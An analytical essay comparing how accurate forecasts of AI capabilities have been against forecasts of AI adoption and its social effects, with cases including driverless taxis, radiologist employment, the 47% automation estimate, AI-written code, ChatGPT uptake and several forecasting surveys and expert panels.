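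In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had likewise seen reasonably good arguments that the time horizon METR measures might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was less than two and a half hours. Six months later, Opus 4.6 passed eight hours, and Cotra's forecast from January already looked too low. If someone had raised every forecast after the surprises of 2022, their forecasts would have been too high in mid-2025 and might still have been too low in early 2026.

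The pace of progress may have changed again. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's range is 1.3 to 3 times as fast, so forecasters who accept that progress has sped up still don't know by how much.

Forecasts of AI capability are a poor standard for judging forecasts of use. Vinton Cerf's 1992 forecast of how many Americans would be online was almost exactly right after seven years, while Hypermind's forecast for the MATH benchmark was too low by a factor of four after ten months. These are extreme cases, and they don't show that use is easier to predict. But when a forecast of AI adoption is off by two or three years, we can't assume that a capability forecast made at the same time would have been more accurate.

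## How forecasts of AI adoption and social effects have fared

Few forecasts of how people will use AI include both a number and a date, so they are harder to score than forecasts of benchmark results. The best-documented ones are famous, several because they seemed to fail, so we can't use them to estimate how often forecasts of AI use come true. But we can follow each one from capability to adoption to social consequence and find where it went wrong.

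### Self-driving cars

Around 2017, executives at car and technology companies promised self-driving cars within a few years. Brooks (2026) lists 20 of these promises in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, 18 of which were due by the end of 2025. By his count, the companies had kept none of those 18, and some were seven years overdue.

Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who taught at MIT and founded a company that sold thousands of factory robots. On 1 January 2018 he published his own dated predictions, and he has scored them every year since. He thinks that research, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change each move at a different speed, and that many people go wrong by assuming the speeds are the same. Most of his predictions give the earliest year in which something could happen. These are the ones about driverless taxis:

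| Driverless taxi service | Earliest date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo offers a less restricted service |
| In ten major US cities, with cars that people drive themselves at other times | 2025 | Waymo is in 15 cities, but its cars are only taxis |
| In 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Not yet |
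| In one major US city, with pick-up and drop-off anywhere in some area | 2032 | Arguably since 2024, in San Francisco |
| On every street in Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | 2035 | Not yet |

A prediction of this kind can fail only if the event happens early, so someone who gave 2100 as the earliest date for everything would have a perfect record so far. Comparing Brooks's hit rate with the executives' rate of zero would be unfair, because their promises could fail only if the event happened late. Still, his dates were informative, because he published them when much of the industry expected driverless cars by about 2020, and he was much closer.

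The 2032 date is disputed. Brooks accepts that Waymo's service "looks and feels like" what he expected eight years later, but he doesn't count it because remote staff help the cars in situations the software can't handle confidently. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars at dark traffic lights sent more requests for help than the staff could keep up with, and stationary cars blocked junctions.

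More recent data suggest that Waymo's cars need help much less often than Brooks says. He repeats a common belief that they need it every few miles. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports figures from California's regulator for the third quarter of 2026. The cars drove 33.3 million miles and made 161,824 stops at which remote staff helped, or one every 206 miles. The count may leave out help that a car received without stopping, but Brooks's figure would be right only if the count left out almost all of the help.

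Whether Brooks was wrong depends on what he was forecasting. In 2018 a self-driving car meant one that needed no human input at all, and no car yet meets that standard. But people in San Francisco can order a taxi with nobody at the wheel, so his date of 2032 was much too late as a forecast of adoption.

Oh reports that Waymo's paid rides have since grown from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in spring 2026, which works out to doubling about every seven months. In January 2026, Brooks thought Waymo had a good chance of expanding from five US cities to ten during the year. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that it was in 15 by the end of October.

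Waymo (2025) also forecast that it would provide a million rides a week by the end of 2026. Rides would have to double once more after the spring to reach that, and at the earlier pace they would have done so by the autumn. In California, however, where two of Waymo's three oldest markets are, Hubbard puts the September figure at about 357,000 rides a week, only 50% more than a year before. At that rate rides double every 20 months, so meeting the forecast depends mostly on the newer cities. It is also unclear whether the service can pay for itself, since the Alphabet division that includes Waymo and some other businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million.

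Some company promises have been more reliable than others. Tesla's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year, but a month later he spoke of doubling a fleet of about 30. Waymo said it would open in two more cities in 2025, and it did. That was a much easier forecast than the ones executives made in 2017, because Waymo was promising to repeat within a year what it had already done in three cities.

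Companies promised safer roads more often than any other social effect. Waymo calculates that in 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. This is the company's own analysis, but the difference is large. It is too early to look for an effect on national accident figures, because 270 million miles is less than 0.01% of the more than three trillion that Americans drive each year. A less welcome effect is that nearly 48% of the miles Waymo's cars drove in California in the third quarter were without a passenger.

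### Radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, would do better than radiologists within five years. According to Inside Story, he then added, "It might be ten years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already," which many retellings leave out. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, calls the prediction "extraordinarily poor on the face of it" and thinks we should judge it separately from the advice.

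Hinton's prediction was about capability. As a general statement it was wrong after five years, but it is harder to judge after ten. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers than those working without it, and had 44% fewer scans to read. But a radiologist still looked at every woman's scan, so the trial did not test AI alone. Breast screening is also only one of a radiologist's tasks. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

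The advice rested on a forecast of a social consequence, that hospitals would soon need far fewer radiologists. That forecast has clearly failed so far. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) puts radiologists' average salary in 2025 at $571,000. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the US government expects the number of radiologists to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, though this forecast could also fail.

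Hinton's capability forecast was too early, but his advice would have been doubtful even if the forecast had been right. The number of radiologists a country needs depends on how many scans doctors order and how long each one takes. If AI cut the time per scan by 20% and the number of scans rose by 40%, hospitals would need 12% more radiologists (0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12). The radiologists who spoke to CNN attributed the growth in demand to more use of imaging and an ageing population. A forecaster could have foreseen both trends in 2016 without knowing anything about AI.

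Timing also matters more for Hinton's advice than for his prediction. A doctor who started specialist training in 2016 would have finished around 2021 and had about five years of well-paid work since. If AI replaced every radiologist next year, Hinton would have been nearly right about capability, but hospitals that had followed his advice would have been short of staff during those years.

The forecast may also have influenced the outcome. A trainee doctor writing in The New Republic calls Hinton's words "consequential" and remembers many articles in the late 2010s about the end of radiology. If such predictions discouraged students from entering the field, they made radiologists scarcer and better paid, which made the forecast look less accurate. The record number of training places suggests any such effect has not lasted.

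### The 47% estimate

The best-known forecast about AI and jobs is Frey and Osborne's (2013) estimate, in *The Future of Employment*, that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation. Coelli and Borland (2019) explain the method in *Behind the headline number*. Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning experts first judged whether computers could do all the tasks in each of 70 occupations, and decided that they could for 37. Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model to relate these judgements to nine characteristics of the jobs, such as originality, persuasion and finger dexterity, and to estimate a probability of automation for all 702 occupations. They classed occupations with a probability of at least 70% as "high risk".

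Frey and Osborne estimated what computers could do, perhaps within a decade or two, and wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". Oxford Martin School's *Automation and the future of work*, which gives their side, goes further and says that the study "wasn't even a prediction". Many people took the result to mean that 47% of jobs would disappear. They had some reason to be confused, because the paper said that computers were likely to replace high-probability occupations "relatively soon", and Frey later told the New Statesman that it was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there".

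The estimate has done badly as a forecast of job losses. Coelli and Borland found that employment in the high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4% between 2013 and 2018, compared with 10.9% in the others. The gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Employment in one high-risk occupation, personal care aide, nearly doubled. ITIF (2022), a Washington think tank, looked at a longer period, to the end of 2021, and found that occupations with higher risk scores tended to have slower job growth. But the correlation was only 0.26, so the scores account for about 7% of the variation in job growth (0.26² = 0.07). Employment of insurance underwriters, who had the highest risk score, grew by 16.4%.

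Frey and Osborne had not set out to forecast employment, so Coelli and Borland tested only whether the probabilities helped to explain which occupations grew. The probabilities helped a little on their own, but added almost nothing once the researchers accounted for an older distinction between routine and non-routine work. Employment in routine office and sales jobs grew by about 1%, while employment in the other groups grew by 11 or 12%. Judgements by machine learning experts therefore explained employment growth no better than a simple classification that economists already used.

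The 47% figure also depends heavily on how high a job's probability of automation must be for it to count as high-risk. Using slightly different employment data, Coelli and Borland got 64% of jobs with a threshold of 50%, and 31% with a threshold of 90%. Either number would have been about as justified as a headline figure as 47%.

These tests all measure employment, but the study was about capability. Its table of occupations gives taxi drivers and chauffeurs an 89% probability of automation and developers of application software about 4%. Thirteen years later, driverless taxis serve parts of 15 American cities, and programmers widely use AI to write code. Frey and Osborne thought creative and social tasks would hold automation back, but AI has turned out better at some of them than they expected. Their horizon of a decade or two runs until 2033, but the order in which capabilities arrived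 is already evidence that what is often called a failed forecast of job losses was partly wrong about capability.

Newer surveys avoid the confusion by asking about capability and its effects separately. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) described three possible levels of AI capability in 2030 to economists, AI company staff, superforecasters and others, and asked what would happen to the economy at each level. They told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation or social norms might delay its use. The experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they disagreed about how very capable AI would affect it, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Their disagreement doesn't measure how wrong the forecasts are, but forecasts that are far apart can't all be accurate.

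### How much code AI writes

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months (by September 2025 at the latest), and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve (by March 2026). He expected programmers to keep deciding what the code should do.

The first forecast was almost certainly wrong for the world's code as a whole. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 79% of developers used an AI tool. If the other 21% produced as much code per person as the users did, AI could have written at most 79% of the total, even if the users wrote none themselves. For AI to reach 90%, users would have had to produce about 2.4 times as much code per person as non-users, all of it written by AI.

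Direct measurements are lower still. In a study published in *Science* in January 2026, Simone Daniotti and colleagues trained a program to recognise AI-written code and estimated that AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions by American programmers on GitHub at the end of 2024. The share has surely risen since then. At Google, AI generated more than a quarter of new code in October 2024, which engineers then reviewed (Pichai, 2024). Google's share was about half by early 2026 (Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*), whereas Amodei had said that AI might be writing "essentially all" code by March. Most companies had probably not reached half by then, since Google builds these tools and has a strong incentive to use them.

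Amodei defended the forecast in October 2025, saying it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. If so, it came true at Anthropic about a month later than he had predicted, but his date was much too early for the industry as a whole. He had not said in March whose code he meant, and most people who heard him assumed he meant everyone's.

Even within one company, AI's share of the code depends on what is counted. Suppose AI writes 900 lines for a programmer, who deletes 500 of them and adds 100. AI wrote 90% of all the lines (900 out of 1,000) but 80% of the lines she kept (400 out of 500). If she also had AI write 2,000 lines of test scripts and then threw them away, the first figure would rise to 97% and the second would not change. Neither figure shows who did the difficult part. Reported numbers can therefore differ widely and all be correct if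 one company counts accepted suggestions, another counts lines in the finished product, and a researcher counts functions on GitHub.

This forecast of adoption included a forecast of capability. AI could already write most routine code by late 2025, so most of the error seems to have been about how quickly programmers would hand the work over. Amodei also suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years, according to Karger and colleagues. It is too early to judge that forecast. The evidence so far is limited to young workers, and it is disputed. Karger and colleagues cite a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found a similar fall in young people's employment but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted AI.

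### ChatGPT's users

Some forecasts of AI adoption have been far too low. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, its employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, as Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023. ChatGPT had a million users after five days, ten times the highest guess.

The staff knew the most about the product, and they didn't have to forecast the model's capabilities because it already existed and they had used it. They may have expected so little because similar models had been available to programmers for months without attracting much attention outside the field. Their error was entirely about adoption, which no other forecast discussed here isolates so well. The case fits the common claim that capabilities are easier to forecast than adoption, though it was an informal bet on a single week.

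Two years later OpenAI was too optimistic, but its error was much smaller. In December 2024 it told the *Financial Times* that it aimed to reach a billion users over the following year. About 800 million people used ChatGPT weekly by October 2025, and about 900 million by February 2026. A target is not quite a forecast, since companies often set targets they don't expect to meet. But an error of 10 to 20% is small next to forecasters' errors on the MATH benchmark, and it suggests adoption becomes much easier to predict once there is a growth curve to extend.

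### Do the errors run one way?

| Forecast | Capability | Adoption | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives, about 2017: self-driving cars within a few years | Late | Late, now growing fast | Safer per mile, but too few miles to change national figures |
| Brooks, 2018: taxis that pick up anywhere, 2032 at the earliest | Not yet, if remote help rules it out | About eight years early | None predicted |
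| Hinton, 2016: AI better than radiologists by 2021 or 2026 | Late, and clearest in narrow tasks | Mostly as an aid | Employment rose instead of falling |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013: 47% of jobs open to automation | Partly in the wrong order | None predicted | None predicted, but readers expected job losses that did not follow |
| Amodei, 2025: 90% of code by September 2025 | Largely there for routine code | Too early for most companies | None in this forecast |
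| OpenAI staff, 2022: at most 100,000 users in a week | Already there | At least ten times higher | None predicted |

The executives and Amodei expected too much adoption too soon, while Brooks and OpenAI's staff expected too little. Halving every adoption forecast to correct for hype would have made the bets on ChatGPT even less accurate.

The mistaken forecasts about jobs all predicted losses that have not appeared so far. This pattern may reflect which forecasts become famous more than how people forecast. Someone who said in 2016 that hospitals would still be hiring radiologists in 2026 was right, but nobody had a reason to quote the prediction. A large rise in unemployment before 2030 would break this pattern and make Amodei's forecast a famous success.

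The failed forecasts by the executives, Hinton, and Frey and Osborne were also partly wrong about capabilities. A late capability delays everything that depends on it, so these failures don't prove that use is harder to predict than capability. Hinton's forecast is the clearest evidence of a separate mistake about consequences, because demand for radiologists grew even where AI had become useful.

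Brooks's list is the least affected by selection, because he fixed it in advance and scores every item. He thinks his predictions have held up well but were slightly too optimistic overall. His largest acknowledged error about adoption concerns electric cars, not AI. In 2018 he wrote that they would make up 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027, and some enthusiasts called him a pessimist. In the first three quarters of 2025 the share was under 8.5%. This doesn't contradict his prediction, which only ruled out reaching 30% before 2027, but he marks himself down anyway.

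## AI forecasts that cover capability and use together

A 1992 forecast of Internet users and a 2021 forecast of test scores differ in too many ways for a fair comparison. In a few recent collections, the same people forecast both AI's capabilities and its use, at about the same time and often for the same date. If they did better on capability, the reason can't be that different people answered or that the use forecasts looked further ahead, though some questions could still have been harder than others.

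### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), 421 people took part, and they could skip any question. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, describes the respondents as fairly junior. About 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, which suggests that this group was more likely than most to expect too much of AI.

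| Question, for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a desktop computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
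| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

A RE-Bench score of 0 matches the code the AI starts from, and a score of 1 matches a strong human solution. The revenue figure is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The five benchmarks measure capability. Revenue measures adoption, although it also depends on prices, and public concern is a social consequence.

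The table seems to support the common claim that forecasts of AI capabilities are more reliable than forecasts of AI use. The benchmark forecasts were mostly close, but revenue was nearly double its forecast and public concern was less than a third of its forecast. Epoch AI interprets the results similarly.

But some of the benchmark forecasts benefited from news that came out during the survey. Part-way through, OpenAI announced its model o3 and reported a score of about 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. AI Digest notes that this was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. The overall median of 40% was so accurate because many people answered afterwards. If the survey had closed in mid-December, the median would have been much too low.

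The RE-Bench result is also less reliable than it looks, because it comes from one model's attempts at five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks two other models might have done better. Some respondents forecast scores above the theoretical maximum of roughly 1.8, probably because they hadn't checked whether there was a limit.

Among the benchmarks, the forecasts were least accurate for Cybench, a hacking test. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents gave and found that many expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores because they would bring more scrutiny. The companies published them anyway, so part of the error in forecasting capability came from misjudging how companies would behave.

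AI Digest also asked about OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models could be:

| Would OpenAI raise its rating? | Median chance given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, from medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion, from medium to high | 40% | Not scored, because OpenAI dropped the category |
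| Acting autonomously, from low to medium | 65% | Yes |

The Brier score for the three scored questions is (0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²) / 3 = 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to everything. Most of the error comes from the question about chemical, biological and similar threats. In its interim review, AI Digest had expected to leave that question unscored because OpenAI had changed its risk framework. Without it, the score would be 0.14, so the decision about how to resolve this one question changes the overall result from fairly good to poor.

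Epoch AI discusses these ratings together with revenue and public concern, as part of AI's effects on the world. But OpenAI's ratings are closer to capability, because they describe what a model could help someone do, and a model can receive a high rating before anybody has misused it. If we count them as capability, the forecasters missed an important capability when they did not expect models to give people with little training meaningful help in creating such a threat.

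### Was the hacking test or the revenue the bigger miss?

Revenue was 1.9 times the forecast and the Cybench score was 1.3 times the forecast, but these ratios are hard to compare because test scores can't exceed 100%. With a forecast of 62%, the Cybench score could have been at most 1.6 times the forecast. If we count failures instead, forecasters expected AI to fail at 38% of the tasks and it failed at 18%, so they were wrong by a factor of 2.1, slightly more than for revenue.

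A better method is to ask how much progress the forecasters expected from the starting value, and how much there was. Revenue tends to grow by multiplication, so we can measure its progress in logarithms, which treat every doubling as an equal step. For a test score *p*, we can use the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. On this scale a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 55%, because it halves the number of failures. Dividing actual progress by forecast progress gives:

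Cybench: [ln(0.82/0.18) − ln(0.35/0.65)] / [ln(0.62/0.38) − ln(0.35/0.65)] = 2.14 / 1.11 ≈ 1.9

Revenue: ln(30.4/4.7) / ln(16/4.7) = 1.87 / 1.23 ≈ 1.5

AI made 1.9 times as much progress on the hacking test as the forecasters expected, and revenue grew 1.5 times as much as they expected, so their capability forecast was further off.

But both starting values were out of date. The $4.7 billion included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. For Cybench, AI Digest told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. If the forecasters had known the right values and expected the same amount of progress from there, they would have forecast about $22 billion and 71%. The ratios would then fall to about 1.3 for revenue and 1.5 for Cybench, so the capability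 miss would still be slightly larger.

Cybench was also the least accurate of the five benchmark forecasts, so it would be unfair to let it represent all of them. These are the ratios for all seven questions, using the starting values in the table and plain scores for RE-Bench:

| Question | Actual progress / forecast progress |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1.0 |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 |
| OSWorld | 1.4 |
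| SWE-bench Verified | 0.7 |
| Cybench | 1.9 |
| Revenue | 1.5 |
| Public concern | 0.2 |

Public concern now has by far the largest error, and revenue has the third largest, just ahead of SWE-bench Verified. This only weakly supports the common claim, because if the seven errors were assigned to the questions at random, both use questions would be among the three worst one time in seven.

The ratio for public concern also depends on very few people. In a poll of 1,000 Americans, the rise from 0.45% to 0.625% is about two people, while the forecasters expected a rise of about fifteen. Their forecast was clearly too high, but a slightly different sample could have doubled the ratio. The SWE-bench ratio depends on its starting value. It would be 0.5 starting from the 71.7% that OpenAI reported for o3, but AI Digest rejected that score because o3 had five attempts at each problem.

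The two errors about use also ran in opposite directions. People paid far more for AI than the forecasters expected and worried about it far less. Raising all the group's forecasts of AI's effects to correct for the revenue error would have made its forecast of public concern even worse.

### Cotra's answers and *AI 2027*

Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts of time horizons and mathematics papers proved too low in 2026, came third of the 421. She had answered on 13 December 2024, about a week before the o3 announcement. She wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been too optimistic about almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, and much too pessimistic about revenue, which she had forecast at about $17 billion.

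Cotra called this the reverse of the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate how useful AI will be in the real world. She suspects she made those errors in earlier years, but she can't check because she hadn't written down clear predictions.

At first she thought she had misread the revenue question as asking for total revenue in 2025, which was close to $17 billion. Then she realised that she must have multiplied the starting value by a growth rate to get her answer, so the forecast was wrong however she had read the question. A more lenient scorer could have accepted her first explanation and counted one of her worst forecasts among her best. Part of the error came from the old starting value. The growth she expected would have given about $24 billion if applied to $6.4 billion.

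Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2026 show how uncertain she was about each kind of question. She gave a range for each forecast, with a 20% chance that the result would be below it and a 20% chance that it would be above it.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Median | Range | Top of range / bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours | 2.7 |
| Combined revenue of the three companies | $110 billion | $60 billion to $300 billion | 5 |
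| Americans who call technology the most important problem | 2% | 1% to 7% | 7 |

Of her three forecasts, she was most confident about the one on capability, as the common claim would suggest. But it was the first to look wrong, and by March she thought it was far too low. The other two aren't due until 31 December. She also predicted which of ten practical and creative tasks AI would be able to do, from organising a child's birthday party to publishing a mathematics paper. She didn't predict whether people would use AI for those tasks.

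*AI 2027*, a scenario that overestimated mid-2025 scores on SWE-bench Verified, includes predictions about companies, governments and the public as well as AI capabilities. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, estimates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that events are moving about 70 to 90% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that pace, a development predicted to take 12 months would take between 13 and 17.

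A single figure for the overall pace can't show whether capability or use is further behind. By the summer of 2025, the coding benchmark score had risen by only a fifth of the predicted amount. If the overall pace was already 70% or more by then, other parts of the scenario must have been closer to schedule. But the estimate of the pace dates from about a year later, and other capability forecasts may also have been closer to schedule than the benchmark.

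### The State of AI Report grades itself

The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the next edition. Its own audit (State of AI Report, 2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions since 2018, a success rate of 57% if a partial hit counts as half.

In July 2026 the authors broke down the 59 predictions graded by then by topic. Their industry predictions, which they describe as being about adoption, products and company behaviour, scored highest at 75%. Research predictions scored 63%, and geopolitics and investment predictions scored 38% each. This looks like evidence against the common claim that capabilities are easier to forecast than use, because the adoption predictions seem to have done better than the capability ones.

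The numbers behind these percentages are very small. The full list of grades in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) also makes it possible to add the ten predictions graded since July:

| Topic | Score in July 2026 | Score with the latest ten added |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 7.5 of 10 (75%) | 7.5 of 11 (68%) |
| Research | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11.5 of 18 (64%) |
| Policy | 4 of 6 (67%) | 4.5 of 7 (64%) |
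| Hardware | 3.5 of 8 (44%) | 3.5 of 8 (44%) |
| Geopolitics | 1.5 of 4 (38%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |
| Investment | 1.5 of 4 (38%) | 1.5 of 4 (38%) |

With one more year, the gap between industry and research shrank from 12 points to 4. Chance often produces even a 12-point gap when there are so few predictions.

The topics don't match capability and use very well either. Only about four of the original ten industry predictions concern what people do with AI. These were that audio tools would attract 100,000 developers, that an app by someone who can't program would go viral, that a large company outside the technology giants would adopt a privacy-preserving kind of machine learning, and that self-driving cars would remain largely experimental. The authors graded all four as hits, but the third required only one company out of about two thousand to adopt the technique, and the fourth was a prediction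 of little change. The other industry predictions cover events such as new companies, fundraising and a laboratory closing. The low scores for investment and geopolitics in July came from predictions about takeovers, funding and a stock-market listing, so they are weak evidence about how people use AI.

The newest industry prediction is a much stricter test of adoption. It was that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from purchases made by AI agents, and that advertising aimed at those agents would reach $5 billion. The authors found no evidence of either and graded the prediction a miss. Dave Chalk's 5% forecast for online shopping in the 1990s failed in the same way.

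The authors grade their own predictions and advertise their record, so they have a reason to want it to look good. They acknowledge this and publish a reason for each grade, which lets readers see where they were generous. In 2021 they predicted that small image-recognition models would match the best existing score with a tenth of the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They counted this as a hit, although the model they cite had about a fifth of the parameters and scored 89.5%, compared with the best existing score of 90.9%. They also counted it as a hit when systems only "make progress" towards beating humans in complex games. Counting both as partial hits would lower the research figure in the July table from 63% to 56%.

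According to the audit, the authors never edit a prediction after publishing it. But their list includes a prediction that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running AI models, which they broadened a year later to "acquires or builds". They graded that as a hit as well.

The authors say their misses are more often about timing than direction. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. They marked the prediction wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. In 2023 they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model, which also happened too late to count. The first prediction is about politics and the second is about company spending, so capability forecasts aren't the only ones that can be too early.

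### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, has since built a panel that should eventually allow a much better comparison. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three of the panel's roughly monthly surveys. The panel has 339 experts, of whom 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry, 68 are economists and 119 work on AI policy. It also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

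For most numerical questions, panellists give a median and a range they think has an even chance of containing the answer. They see the latest data and the exact scoring rules before they answer, and the most accurate can win prizes. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. This survey design removes several weaknesses of older forecast collections, including vague wording and forecasters with little reason to try hard.

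Results are already available for several of the capability forecasts:

| Capability forecast | Experts' median | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 | 31% | 40.7% |
| Best score on the hardest LiveCodeBench Pro problems in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May |
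| Chance that AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027 | 10% | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |

All of these forecasts look too low. AI Digest respondents also forecast the FrontierMath score, about half a year earlier, and came within one point. The experts on Murphy and colleagues' panel were further off, even though they had more time and better information about what Epoch AI had confirmed. Murphy and colleagues told them that the best score was 19%, from Epoch AI's own testing, while many AI Digest respondents had just read OpenAI's claim of 24%. The result was still just inside the typical expert's range of 23% to 41%.

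LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts surveyed in late 2025 expected a score of 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that this jump is smaller than it seems. The test had only 15 problems, and the four best earlier models had solved one each, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The best single score therefore rose from 7% to 33%, but the number of problems solved by at least one model rose only from three to five.

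The task-length question went out on 20 April 2026, when the longest task that AI could complete 80% of the time took a person about 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey closed, and the figure rose to 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the progress that the experts expected by the end of December had happened within three weeks. If the figure then doubled every 207 days, METR's long-run rate, it would reach about 7 hours by the end of the year, twice the experts' forecast. The public's median forecast of 3 hours was already too low in May.

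### An unlikely proof

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute selected seven mathematics problems, the Millennium Prize Problems, and offered $1 million for solving each. Only one had been solved when the panel made its forecasts in 2025. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve another by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. In November 2026 one of the remaining problems, the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers, was proved using AI.

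If the proof counts, the 10% forecast has a Brier score of 0.81. One such surprise would prove little, but this is the most surprising of four results that all support the same conclusion. Experts were too cautious about what AI would be able to do in mathematics, as they were on the 2022 tournament's benchmark questions, which the Forecasting Research Institute also scored.

The panel disagreed widely. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Many of the optimists relied on a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, later identified as the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. One expert instead cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about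 any of the problems. On the related FrontierMath question, a mathematician doubted that language models would ever excel at complex mathematics, arguing that it takes conceptual creativity that doesn't come from patterns in language.

The forecast could still fail on a technicality. The rules require a credible report from the Clay Institute that there is a solution. If people found the proof with AI's help, a majority of five specialists must also agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that the proof probably could not have been produced without AI. The institute normally waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, which would be after the first deadline. The forecast requires only a report, but if the institute doesn't issue one before 2028, the answer for 2027 will be "no".

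### Adoption forecasts that are not yet due

The panel's forecasts about the use of AI in the United States are much harder to judge so far:

| Use forecast | Starting value shown | Experts' median | Next date due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours in which people use generative AI | 2% | 8% in 2027, 18% in 2030 | End of 2027 |
| Ride-hailing trips in driverless cars | 0.27% | 7% in 2027, 20% in 2030 | End of 2027 |
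| Adults who use AI for companionship every day | 6% | 15% in 2030, 30% in 2040 | End of 2027 |
| Share of sales of newly approved drugs that comes from drugs AI helped to discover | 0% | 25% in 2040 | End of 2027 |
| White-collar jobs | Growing by 1.6% a year | 2% total growth from 2025 to 2030 | End of 2027 |
| New hires with at most a year's experience at 15 large technology companies | 7% | About 7% until 2040 | End of 2026 |

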